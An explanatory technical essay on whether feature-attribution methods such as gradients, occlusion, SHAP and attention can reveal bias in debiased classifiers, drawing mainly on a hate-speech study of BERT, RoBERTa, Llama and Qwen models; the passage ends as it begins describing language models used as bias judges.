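# Whether attribution-based bias audits still work on models trained to ignore sensitive features

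## What an attribution audit measures and what debiasing changes

An attribution audit checks a predictive model for bias. The auditor takes a prediction, such as a refused loan or a comment flagged as hateful, and uses a mathematical method to give each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to that prediction. A sensitive feature is an input that directly marks membership of a protected group, such as a gender column in a table or the word "Muslim" in a comment. If a sensitive feature has a large attribution, the auditor has some reason to suspect that the model treats groups differently.

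Developers now often train models to give sensitive features little weight. When such a model has a low attribution score on a sensitive feature, the bias may be gone, or it may have moved to a proxy, an input that is not itself sensitive but is statistically linked to the group, such as a postcode. The training may also have lowered the score while leaving the model's behaviour much as it was. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know what the scores measure and how each kind of debiasing affects them.

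### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the output of a model, say the probability that an applicant will repay, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the input features. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. If the model does not use the feature, the gradient is zero, but the gradient can also be zero for a feature the model does use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The same can happen with a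 group column coded 0 and 1. If the model is flat near 0 and near 1 but steep in between, every applicant has a gradient of zero on that column, although changing the column changes the decision.

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is the coefficient times the value, which is how an analyst would normally break down a linear score. It has the same problem where the function is flat, and it also misses the influence of any feature whose value is zero. If a data set codes women as 0 and men as 1, every woman's attribution for that column is zero, however the model uses it.

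Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with the flat regions. The auditor picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z_t$ is the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the walk, and $g_i(z_t)$ is the gradient on feature $i$ there. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

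The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are valid because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. But if $x_1$ is the group column, an auditor who takes the baseline from the applicant's own group will always find a group score of zero, because the factor $(x_1 - x'_1)$ is zero.

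Occlusion dispenses with gradients. The auditor removes the feature, runs the model again and records the change:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a version of this for words, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without the word, as with "bonehead" in a favourable line about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In text, the auditor must also choose what replaces the removed word (a blank vector, a special mask symbol or nothing), which is again a choice of baseline.

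Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much the output changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features, so most software uses sampling instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the machine learning version its usual name, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting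 Model Predictions*.

The difficulty lies in $v(S)$, because a model normally needs all its inputs. The interventional definition fills the gaps with values from the data at large and disregards any link between the known and the unknown features. The conditional definition averages the output over people who share the known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\right] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

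In the first formula, $X'_{\bar S}$ stands for the filled-in values. The two definitions agree when the features are independent. Suppose a model reads income but not race, and the two are correlated. The interventional score for race is exactly zero, but the conditional score is generally nonzero because knowing a person's race shifts the expected output. Two auditors could both report "the SHAP value of race" for this model, and only the one using the conditional score would get a nonzero value.

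Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement over which definition is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional definition for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional definition evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. In a bias audit, the choice determines whether a proxy's influence is attributed to the sensitive feature. The common KernelSHAP software uses the interventional definition by default, so an auditor who hasn't considered the choice will usually be testing whether the model uses the sensitive feature's column.

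Attention weights are different in kind, because they come from inside the network. Many language models compute weighted averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, with weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

where $e_i$ is a relevance score that the network computes for token $i$. The weights are positive and add up to one, so it is tempting to read them as shares of importance. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, stack many such layers, and the weights of a single layer are then hard to interpret. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found the raw weights almost uniform above the third of six layers in their examples. Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through the layers. As Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information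 in the Transformer*, write it out, each layer's matrix $A$ first becomes $0.5A + 0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the copy of each token that the network passes along unchanged. A related method, attention flow, spreads the scores more evenly over the most attended tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a prediction at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, summarize the result: the measures were often uncorrelated, and one could often find completely different attention weights that gave the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor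 of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that none of this rules out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. The finding about alternative weights is the most worrying for an audit, because if very different weights can produce the same prediction, a developer may be able to lower the attention on identity words without changing the predictions.

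### From a vector to one number

In a table each feature is one number and has one gradient. In text each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient is a vector of the same length. The auditor needs a single score per word. The two usual choices are the mean of the entries and the L2 norm:

$$\text{mean}(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j^2}$$

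The vector (3, −3) has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of about 4.2. The mean keeps the sign, so it can in principle show whether a word pushed the model towards or away from the prediction, but opposite entries cancel. The norm measures only size, so it can't show that direction.

How a gradient is reduced to a single score per word matters a great deal. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label of training texts. The resulting models scored close to 100% on test texts where only the planted tokens indicated the label, while models that had never seen the tokens scored 50%, so the researchers knew which words the models relied on. They then checked how often each attribution method put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking. For BERT, a widely used language model, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision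 between 0.87 and 1 across nine combinations of data set and shortcut, while the mean of the same gradient had a precision between 0.34 and 0.46. The advantage did not carry over to the LSTM, an older type of network, where the L2 norm had a precision of around one half in six of the nine combinations.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) rated methods on several properties, such as faithfulness to the model and agreement with human annotators. On one task with a transformer, input times gradient scored 0.364 with the mean and 0.796 with the L2 norm. They suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. For the plain gradient, however, they found hardly any gap (0.772 against 0.781), which does not fit well with the result of Bastings and colleagues. The discrepancy may come from whether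 the software takes absolute values before averaging, since that stops positive and negative values from cancelling out.

With integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the change in the output only if the entries of each token's vector are summed with their signs. Using the L2 norm instead loses this property, which made the method attractive in theory. An auditor may have to accept that loss to get a score that finds the influential words.

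A text may also contain several identity words. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech classifiers, defines the text's sensitive token reliance as the attribution with the largest absolute value among those words. Using the sum or average instead gave similar results.

### Measures of unfairness

An attribution is evidence about bias and needs something to be evidence of. Wang and colleagues measure bias in a single prediction by exchanging the group named in the input. If $x$ mentions group $g$, let $x^{(g')}$ be the same text with the identity words of group $g'$, and let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicted for the original. With $G$ the set of groups, individual unfairness is

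$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G| - 1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\!\left(x^{(g')}\right) \right|$$

Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 0.70 probability of being toxic. Replacing the group with "Christian" gives 0.40, and replacing it with "Jewish" gives 0.50. The average of the two substitutes is 0.45, so individual unfairness is 0.25. Because the formula averages the substitutes before taking the difference, changes in opposite directions can cancel. If the substitutes had given 0.80 and 0.60, the result would have been zero even though both swaps moved the prediction. This cannot happen with only two groups, because there is only one substitute.

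Occlusion is similar to individual unfairness, since occlusion deletes the identity word and individual unfairness is measured by replacing it. The two should therefore probably agree more often than, for example, attention and individual unfairness.

Group disparities concern a whole set of predictions. For any rate $m$ that one can compute for each group,

$$\mathrm{Disp}_m = \sum_{g \in G} \left| m_g - \bar m \right|$$

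where $\bar m$ is the average over the groups. With two groups this is simply the difference between them. Wang and colleagues apply it to accuracy, to the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the model flags) and to the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that it misses). In lending the usual rate is the approval rate. Equal approval rates satisfy demographic parity, which requires the model's output to be statistically independent of the group. Equal opportunity requires the same independence only among people who deserve the favourable outcome, for instance those who would in fact repay. Equalised odds requires it separately among those who would repay and those who would not.

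A model can show no individual unfairness and still violate demographic parity. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A model can be functionally independent of a feature, meaning that changing the feature never changes the output, while the output still depends statistically on that feature through the model's other inputs.

### Ways to make a model ignore a feature

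The oldest approach is to delete the sensitive feature. The developer drops the gender column or strips identity words from the text, so the model cannot use them. An attribution audit then cannot score the missing column.

Another approach, counterfactual data augmentation, changes the training data. The developer copies each training text, swaps the identity words and keeps the label, so that "female" appears as often as "male" in both toxic and harmless examples. The distinction then does little to help the model predict the label. This method acts directly on the quantity that individual unfairness measures, and low attribution is a by-product. Users can instruct large language models but seldom retrain them, so developers sometimes just add a sentence to the prompt asking the model not to rely on stereotypes.

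Outcome constraints leave the inputs unchanged and require some group disparity to stay small. Begley and colleagues experiment with two such algorithms. One, an adversarial algorithm, trains a second model to infer the protected group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make that inference fail. These constraints don't require a low attribution on the sensitive feature. A model that takes the group as an input may even use it to offset the effect of proxies.

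Finally, the developer can penalise attribution to sensitive features by adding a term to the training loss that grows with their scores. This is the hardest case for an auditor, because the model was trained to lower the same score that the auditor measures. A low score shows only that training lowered the score for that attribution method, on inputs like those in the training set. If the penalty used gradients, the model's output could in principle be flat around each value of the group column but still jump between values. A gradient audit would miss that jump, but occlusion or integrated gradients with a suitable baseline would catch it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces such models.

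### An example with postcodes

Consider 200 loan applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Postcode X has 80 applicants from A and 20 from B, and postcode Y has the other 20 from A and 80 from B. The model approves everyone in X and nobody in Y.

Changing the group label of any of the 200 applicants while keeping the postcode fixed leaves the decision the same, so individual unfairness is zero. The group label's gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion score and interventional Shapley value are also zero. Its conditional Shapley value is nonzero because the label helps to predict the postcode. Yet the approval rate is 80% in group A and 20% in group B, a gap of 60 percentage points.

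Deleting the group label would change nothing here, nor would swapping labels in the training data or penalising the label's attribution, which is already zero. Only a constraint on outcomes would change the model. Suppose the lender approves a share $p$ of applicants in X and a share $q$ in Y, without looking at the group. The approval rates are then $0.8p + 0.2q$ for A and $0.2p + 0.8q$ for B, which are equal only if $p = q$. So a lender that may not use the group label can equalise the rates only by ceasing to use the postcode. A lender that may use the label could instead approve 50 of the 80 applicants from A in X, and from B all 20 in X and 30 of the 80 in Y. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, but the label would affect decisions and its attribution would no longer be zero. The audit would therefore pass the original model, which has a 60-point gap, and flag this one,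 which has no gap.

The first model is not necessarily unfair. If everyone in X would repay and nobody in Y would, the model makes no mistakes, and it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds while failing demographic parity. Begley and colleagues also consider conditional demographic parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike on certain permitted variables. If postcode is permitted, there is no gap left to explain, because both groups fare the same within each postcode. An attribution method cannot determine whether postcode should be permitted, so someone has to decide.

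The pattern also appears outside toy examples. When Begley and colleagues retrained an income classifier on census data until it ignored sex, the gap in favourable predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. In text, proxies are harder to spot than a postcode. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found hate speech classifiers were biased against African-American English, a dialect that a writer can use without naming any group.

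### Three uses of an audit

People run attribution audits for different purposes, and the scores must meet different requirements for each. The least demanding purpose is to rank predictions within one model. For example, a moderation team may have thousands of flagged comments but time to review only a few hundred, and want to start with those where bias is most likely. The scores then need only be higher where individual unfairness is higher. Wang and colleagues test this with what they call fairness correlation, the Pearson correlation between sensitive token reliance and individual unfairness. They calculate it separately for each combination of predicted class and group, then average the absolute values.

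Dividing all the scores by ten does not change a correlation. An attribution penalty could therefore shrink every score on identity words but leave the ranking intact, and the audit would still find the worst predictions. The penalty could also remove the meaningful part of the scores and leave noise. The size of the scores does not show which has happened.

Comparing models is harder because the scale of the attribution scores matters. The auditor tries to pick the fairest of several models, perhaps one ordinary and some debiased, by looking for the lowest average reliance on sensitive features. If one developer's training has divided all the scores by ten, that model will look ten times better without necessarily behaving any better. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why comparisons across debiased models may be less reliable than comparisons within one. They also judge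 the method by whether it beats measuring individual unfairness directly on a validation set, which is a sensible standard. An auditor who has a list of identity words and can run the model can measure unfairness directly by swapping the words, often with less computation than attributions require.

The most demanding use of an attribution audit is to pass or fail a single model against a threshold. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) propose such a test in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*. They treat demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute, so a mean absolute value well above zero counts as a violation. They set the threshold by shuffling the attribute at random and measuring the SHAP value that remains. They tried this on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the tool itself, so they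 trained a model to imitate it. In that model, race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the shuffled attribute.

That result is reasonable evidence that the imitation model used race. But the postcode example contradicts the equivalence behind the test, since the lender with the 60-point gap passes and the lender with equal approval rates may fail. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, Jain and colleagues use a finer test, which compares how the SHAP values for race are distributed in each racial group. A model that doesn't use the race column passes that test too, because its interventional SHAP values for race are zero for everyone. If developers know that a regulator will apply such a threshold, an obvious way to meet it is to train on the score.

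## Hate speech classifiers before any attribution penalty

The most detailed evidence on text comes from a hate speech study by Wang and colleagues, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They describe it as the first systematic study of how explainability and fairness relate in hate speech detection. They built toxicity classifiers, applied conventional debiasing to them, and tested whether attributions could reveal bias. Attributions did fairly well at finding the biased predictions within one model, but poorly at picking the fairest of several models. The study also includes models trained with an attribution penalty, but the models in these experiments had not been trained on the score that the auditor reads.

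### The comments and the models

The comments come from Civil Comments, an online discussion platform that shut down in 2017. According to Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, the public archive contains about 2 million comments, with labels for toxicity and for mentions of identity groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test set with crowdsourced identity labels.

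Wang and colleagues use two data sets, which they call Civil Comments and Jigsaw. According to the catalogue entry for TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias*, the second comes from the same defunct platform as the first, despite its different name. The two samples may overlap. A result that holds on both probably doesn't depend on one random draw of comments, but it could still fail on another website.

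The study covers race, gender and religion. For each, the researchers kept only comments that contained words for one group and none for the others, and they removed comments with insulting references to a group. Each remaining comment therefore has a clear counterpart for every other group, which is needed to measure individual unfairness. The filter also leaves out comments that point to a group only through dialect or topic, so the experiments cannot show how well an audit works with such proxies. The race test on Civil Comments yields 4,000 predictions per model. The religion test on Jigsaw has only a few hundred comments, so its results are noisy.

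Two of the models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, are encoders, which read the whole comment at once and output a class. Wang and colleagues trained them on labelled comments, sometimes on one bias type at a time and sometimes on all three together. The others, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion, are decoders, which are general-purpose language models that write text word by word. The researchers did not train these for the task. They gave each model a definition of toxicity and the comment, and asked for a yes or no.

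The researchers left out models that reason in writing before they answer. They had found that these models' predictions depend mainly on the intermediate reasoning and much less directly on the comment, which complicates attribution to the comment's words. This limits the study, since many current language models work that way.

They compared 16 attribution variants. Most are methods introduced earlier, with separate versions for the mean and the L2 norm where a method gives each word a vector. They also included three other methods. DeepLift compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference back to the words. DecompX, for encoders only, traces each word's contribution through the layers to the output. Progressive Inference, for decoders only, tracks how the prediction changes as the model processes more of the text.

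### Conventional debiasing moves the measures in different directions

Wang and colleagues tried six debiasing methods on the encoders. Group balance gives each group the same number of training examples, and group-class balance does so separately for toxic and harmless comments. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model relies less on any single cue. Attention entropy trains the model to spread its attention over more words. This changes an internal quantity that an auditor might read, but it doesn't single out identity words. Causal debiasing aims to keep only the links between words and labels that hold when the group changes.

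The table gives BERT's results for race on Civil Comments. All figures are percentages or percentage points, so an individual unfairness of 3.17 means that swapping the group changed the predicted probability by about three percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy disparity | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
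| Ordinary | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Group balance | 79.25 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Group-class balance | 78.00 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 76.83 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.53 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.80 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |

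Counterfactual augmentation cut individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50, by far the largest improvement. But the gap between the groups in missed toxic comments grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points, and the gap in wrongly flagged comments from 0.50 to 5.88. Causal debiasing narrowed the gap in missed comments but increased individual unfairness.

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on two data sets, both on race alone and on all bias types, which gives eight comparisons for race. After counterfactual augmentation, individual unfairness fell in all eight, the false positive disparity rose in all eight, and the false negative disparity rose in seven. In the table's BERT models, however, the false negative disparity fell for gender (from 11.98 to 7.57) and religion (from 30.9 to 24.12), so the conflict seems particular to comments about race.

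One possible explanation is that the model had been using identity words to compensate for differences in how people write about each group. Suppose toxic comments about group A use milder language than toxic comments about group B. A model that treats A's identity words as a sign of toxicity will catch more of the toxic comments about A. After training on swapped copies, the model treats both groups' identity words alike, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about A but misses more toxic ones. The gaps between the groups in both error rates can then widen. Similarly, the lender in the postcode example could use postcodes and still equalise approval rates only if it also used the group label. The explanation for the classifiers is a guess, and testing it would require comparing how people write about each group.

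Across all the encoders, the six methods reduced individual unfairness in half of the cases on Civil Comments and in about 64% on Jigsaw. Only counterfactual augmentation reduced it for every model, bias type and data set. The results of causal debiasing were inconsistent. It reduced individual unfairness for gender in all four encoders on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw, and for religion in only one encoder on Civil Comments but in all four on Jigsaw. Both sets of comments come from the same platform, so chance differences between samples or training runs are a likely cause, particularly for gender, where the average was below one point before debiasing.

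Debiasing the decoders meant changing their prompts. One version included an instruction to imagine a world without the relevant bias, and another included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The instruction not to rely on stereotypes lowered individual unfairness for all three bias types on both data sets. With Qwen3-4B on Civil Comments, unfairness fell from 2.55 to 2.02 for race and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion. The instruction to imagine an unbiased world raised the same model's unfairness for race to 2.98.

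Llama's results show that a low unfairness score can be worthless. When the prompt included a few worked examples, Llama's individual unfairness on Civil Comments fell to 0.11 for race and 0.13 for gender, lower than with any other prompt and lower than for any ordinary or conventionally debiased encoder. But its accuracy was only 46% for race and 29% for gender. Both are worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, probably because the model gave nearly every comment the same answer. Swapping an identity word hardly affects such a model because its answer hardly depends on the comment at all. An auditor who looks for low unfairness, or for low attribution on identity words, also needs to check accuracy.

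### How the fairness correlation works

Wang and colleagues compare each comment's sensitive token reliance with its individual unfairness to test whether attributions can locate biased predictions. If the method works, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness.

They first sort the comments into cells by predicted class and group. For race, two classes and two groups give four cells. Without this step, a method could score well just because toxic predictions had both higher attributions and higher unfairness than harmless ones. The two numbers would then correlate across the whole data set even if they were unrelated among the toxic predictions.

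Within a cell for class $c$ and group $g$, let $s_i$ be the reliance for comment $i$ and $u_i$ its individual unfairness, with means $\bar s$ and $\bar u$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r_{c,g} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(u_i - \bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}}$$

and the fairness correlation is the average size of these values over all the cells, where $C$ is the set of classes and $G$ the set of groups:

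$$\mathrm{FC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|G|} \sum_{c,g} \left| r_{c,g} \right|$$

For example, a cell might contain four comments with reliance scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and unfairness values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. The numerator is 0.006 and the denominator is about 0.0067, so the correlation is 0.89.

We take the absolute value of $r_{c,g}$ because some attributions have a sign. Identity words may mostly push the model towards its prediction in one cell and mostly away from it in another, and unfairness can be high in both. But the absolute value can overstate how useful signed methods are to an auditor. If the correlation in a cell is −0.6, the most biased comments are at the bottom of the list, and the auditor has to know that to use it. The absolute value also makes a useless method score slightly above zero. With around 1,000 comments in each cell, random scores would give a fairness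 correlation of about 0.03.

Because of the averaging, the fairness correlation tests only the ranking within each cell, that is, within one group and predicted class. A moderation team with a single queue would therefore do better to make a separate list for each cell and take the top of each than to rank all the comments together.

### Which attributions found the biased predictions

The results for race on Civil Comments, with no debiasing, differ a great deal between methods and between the two models.

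| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
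| DecompX | 0.40 | – |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Progressive Inference | – | 0.025 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, as its similarity to individual unfairness would suggest. Attention also did well, despite doubts about whether it explains a model's predictions. On Qwen, the best scores were only about half as high, attention did much worse, and attention rollout and KernelSHAP were no better than random scores. KernelSHAP's poor result matters because SHAP values are popular with auditors. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations, and a comment may have too many words for the sample to give any of them a stable score.

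Wang and colleagues report that, for the best methods, most correlations were statistically significant in every cell or all but one. With so many comments, though, even a weak correlation can be significant. A linear fit on the reliance scores accounts for 44% of the variation in unfairness when the correlation is 0.66, and about 10% when it is 0.32.

If a team reviewed only the top tenth of a list and both numbers were normally distributed, the comments it reviewed would on average be 1.2 standard deviations more unfair than the typical comment at a correlation of 0.66, and 0.6 at 0.32. Individual unfairness is very unlikely to be normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest a useful shortcut for BERT and a modest one for Qwen.

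The pattern held in some further tests. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with models judging the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men and women, and occlusion and the L2 scores could again reach high correlations. Occlusion also worked consistently on two models that had not been trained to follow human values. In another test, the researchers computed reliance from only a handful of pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured gender bias with 222 words per gender. The correlations barely changed, which matters in practice because nobody can list every word that marks a group.

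### Why the L2 norm beat the mean

With the plain gradient, the L2 norm scored 0.50 on BERT and the mean scored 0.06, although both summarise the same vector. Wang and colleagues say mean-based scores do worse because they depend on the direction of each word's contribution being correct, while attention and L2 scores don't.

A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let $g$ be the gradient at the identity word, a vector with one entry for each of the $k$ entries of the word's embedding. Replacing the word with one for another group moves the embedding by some vector $\delta$. For a small move, the change in the output is approximately the dot product of the two, and the size of a dot product is limited by the lengths of the vectors:

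$$\left| f(x^{(g')}) - f(x) \right| \approx |g \cdot \delta| \le \|g\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2$$

So if the L2 norm of the gradient is small, no swap of a given size can change the output much where the approximation holds. The mean of the gradient, by contrast, is the dot product of $g$ with a vector whose entries all equal $1/k$, so it measures how the output would change if every entry of the embedding rose by the same amount. Replacing one word with another does not do that, so there is little reason to expect the mean to track individual unfairness.

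For input times gradient, the mean is $g \cdot x / k$, where $x$ is now the word's own embedding. This measures the effect of shrinking the word towards nothing, which is somewhat like deleting it, and it scored better on BERT, at 0.30. Integrated gradients follow the whole path from a baseline to the word, and their mean scored 0.45. Occlusion removes the word and scored 0.62. On BERT, these signed scores did better the closer they came to measuring a real change of word. But this pattern does not fully explain the results, because DeepLift also measures a change from a reference and its mean scored only 0.06, and the mean of integrated gradients fell to 0.04 on Qwen.

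Occlusion helps test whether direction is the problem. Its score is a single number with a reliable sign, because it comes from running the model twice. Discarding the sign raised the correlation only from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and slightly lowered it on Qwen, so keeping the sign does little harm when the sign is correct.

### Faithful attributions were not better at finding bias

Researchers usually judge an attribution method by its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model relies on. Wang and colleagues tested whether more faithful methods are better at finding bias, using two standard measures of faithfulness. For comprehensiveness, they masked the highest-scoring words and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall indicates greater faithfulness, since it shows that the words mattered. For sufficiency, they masked all the other words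 instead, so a smaller fall indicates greater faithfulness. They averaged each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 5% to the top 50% of words.

There was no clear relationship between how faithful an attribution method was and how well it found bias. On BERT, DecompX was the most faithful method on both measures (16.08 for comprehensiveness and −2.77 for sufficiency), but its fairness correlation was a middling 0.40. The absolute version of occlusion had the best fairness correlation but almost the worst comprehensiveness, at 0.79. For integrated gradients, the mean version was far more faithful than the L2 norm version (10.68 against 4.81 on comprehensiveness), but the L2 norm version was better at finding bias.

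Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that faithfulness is measured on every word in the comment, while the fairness correlation uses only the identity words, so a method can rank insults and filler words correctly and still give the wrong score to the word "Muslim". The second is that faithfulness tests mask words, while individual unfairness is measured by replacing the mention of one group with another.

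A third reason is probably that some methods ignore the sign of an attribution. Suppose a comment contains one word that strongly supports the prediction "toxic" and another that strongly opposes it. A method that uses absolute values ranks both words at the top. Masking both barely changes the probability, so comprehensiveness is low. But an identity word that pushes the model strongly away from "toxic" is just as relevant to a bias audit as one that pushes it towards that prediction.

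Wang and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a method for a fairness audit by its faithfulness alone. An auditor could instead test the candidate methods on some comments for which they have measured individual unfairness. But an auditor who can do that could swap the words in all the comments. Attributions are most useful where swapping is difficult, for instance because it would turn a comment about a particular historical event into nonsense.

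### Low correlations where little unfairness was left

The main detection results for debiased models cover only the models with the most individual unfairness, which Wang and colleagues chose because they considered detection most important there. For BERT, these were the ordinary model and those with group balance and causal debiasing. For Qwen3-4B, they were the plain prompt, the prompt with worked examples and the request to imagine an unbiased world. The selection leaves out the two most effective kinds of debiasing, counterfactual augmentation and the direct instruction. The good correlations therefore come largely from models in which debiasing had done little to reduce individual unfairness or had made it worse.

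In the full results, which also cover the other models, correlations were low mainly where there was little individual unfairness, as after counterfactual augmentation. Wang and colleagues think this does not substantially undermine attributions as a way to identify bias, because such models make fewer biased predictions and finding them is less important.

Simple statistics support them up to a point. Suppose that reliance equals individual unfairness plus random noise. Write $\sigma_u$ for the standard deviation of unfairness across comments and $\sigma_e$ for that of the noise. The correlation is then

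$$r = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If unfairness and noise both have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 0.71. If debiasing cuts the standard deviation of unfairness to 0.5 points and leaves the noise unchanged, the correlation drops to 0.16. The attributions are no worse in this example, but there is less unfairness for them to detect.

However, the correlation could also be low because debiasing broke the link between attributions and unfairness. And a low average doesn't rule out a few badly biased predictions. If a swap moves one comment in a hundred by 40 points and the rest by 0.1, the average is 0.5, about the same as for BERT after counterfactual augmentation. An auditor would want to find that one comment. Testing whether attributions can help would require checking that the comments with the largest remaining swings still come near the top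 of the list. Until that is done, it seems safest to treat the detection results as evidence only about models with a fair amount of unfairness left.

### Language models as judges

A simpler approach would be to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions for race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes had influenced the answer. In the other, they asked which words had influenced it most, and counted the prediction as biased if an identity word was among them.

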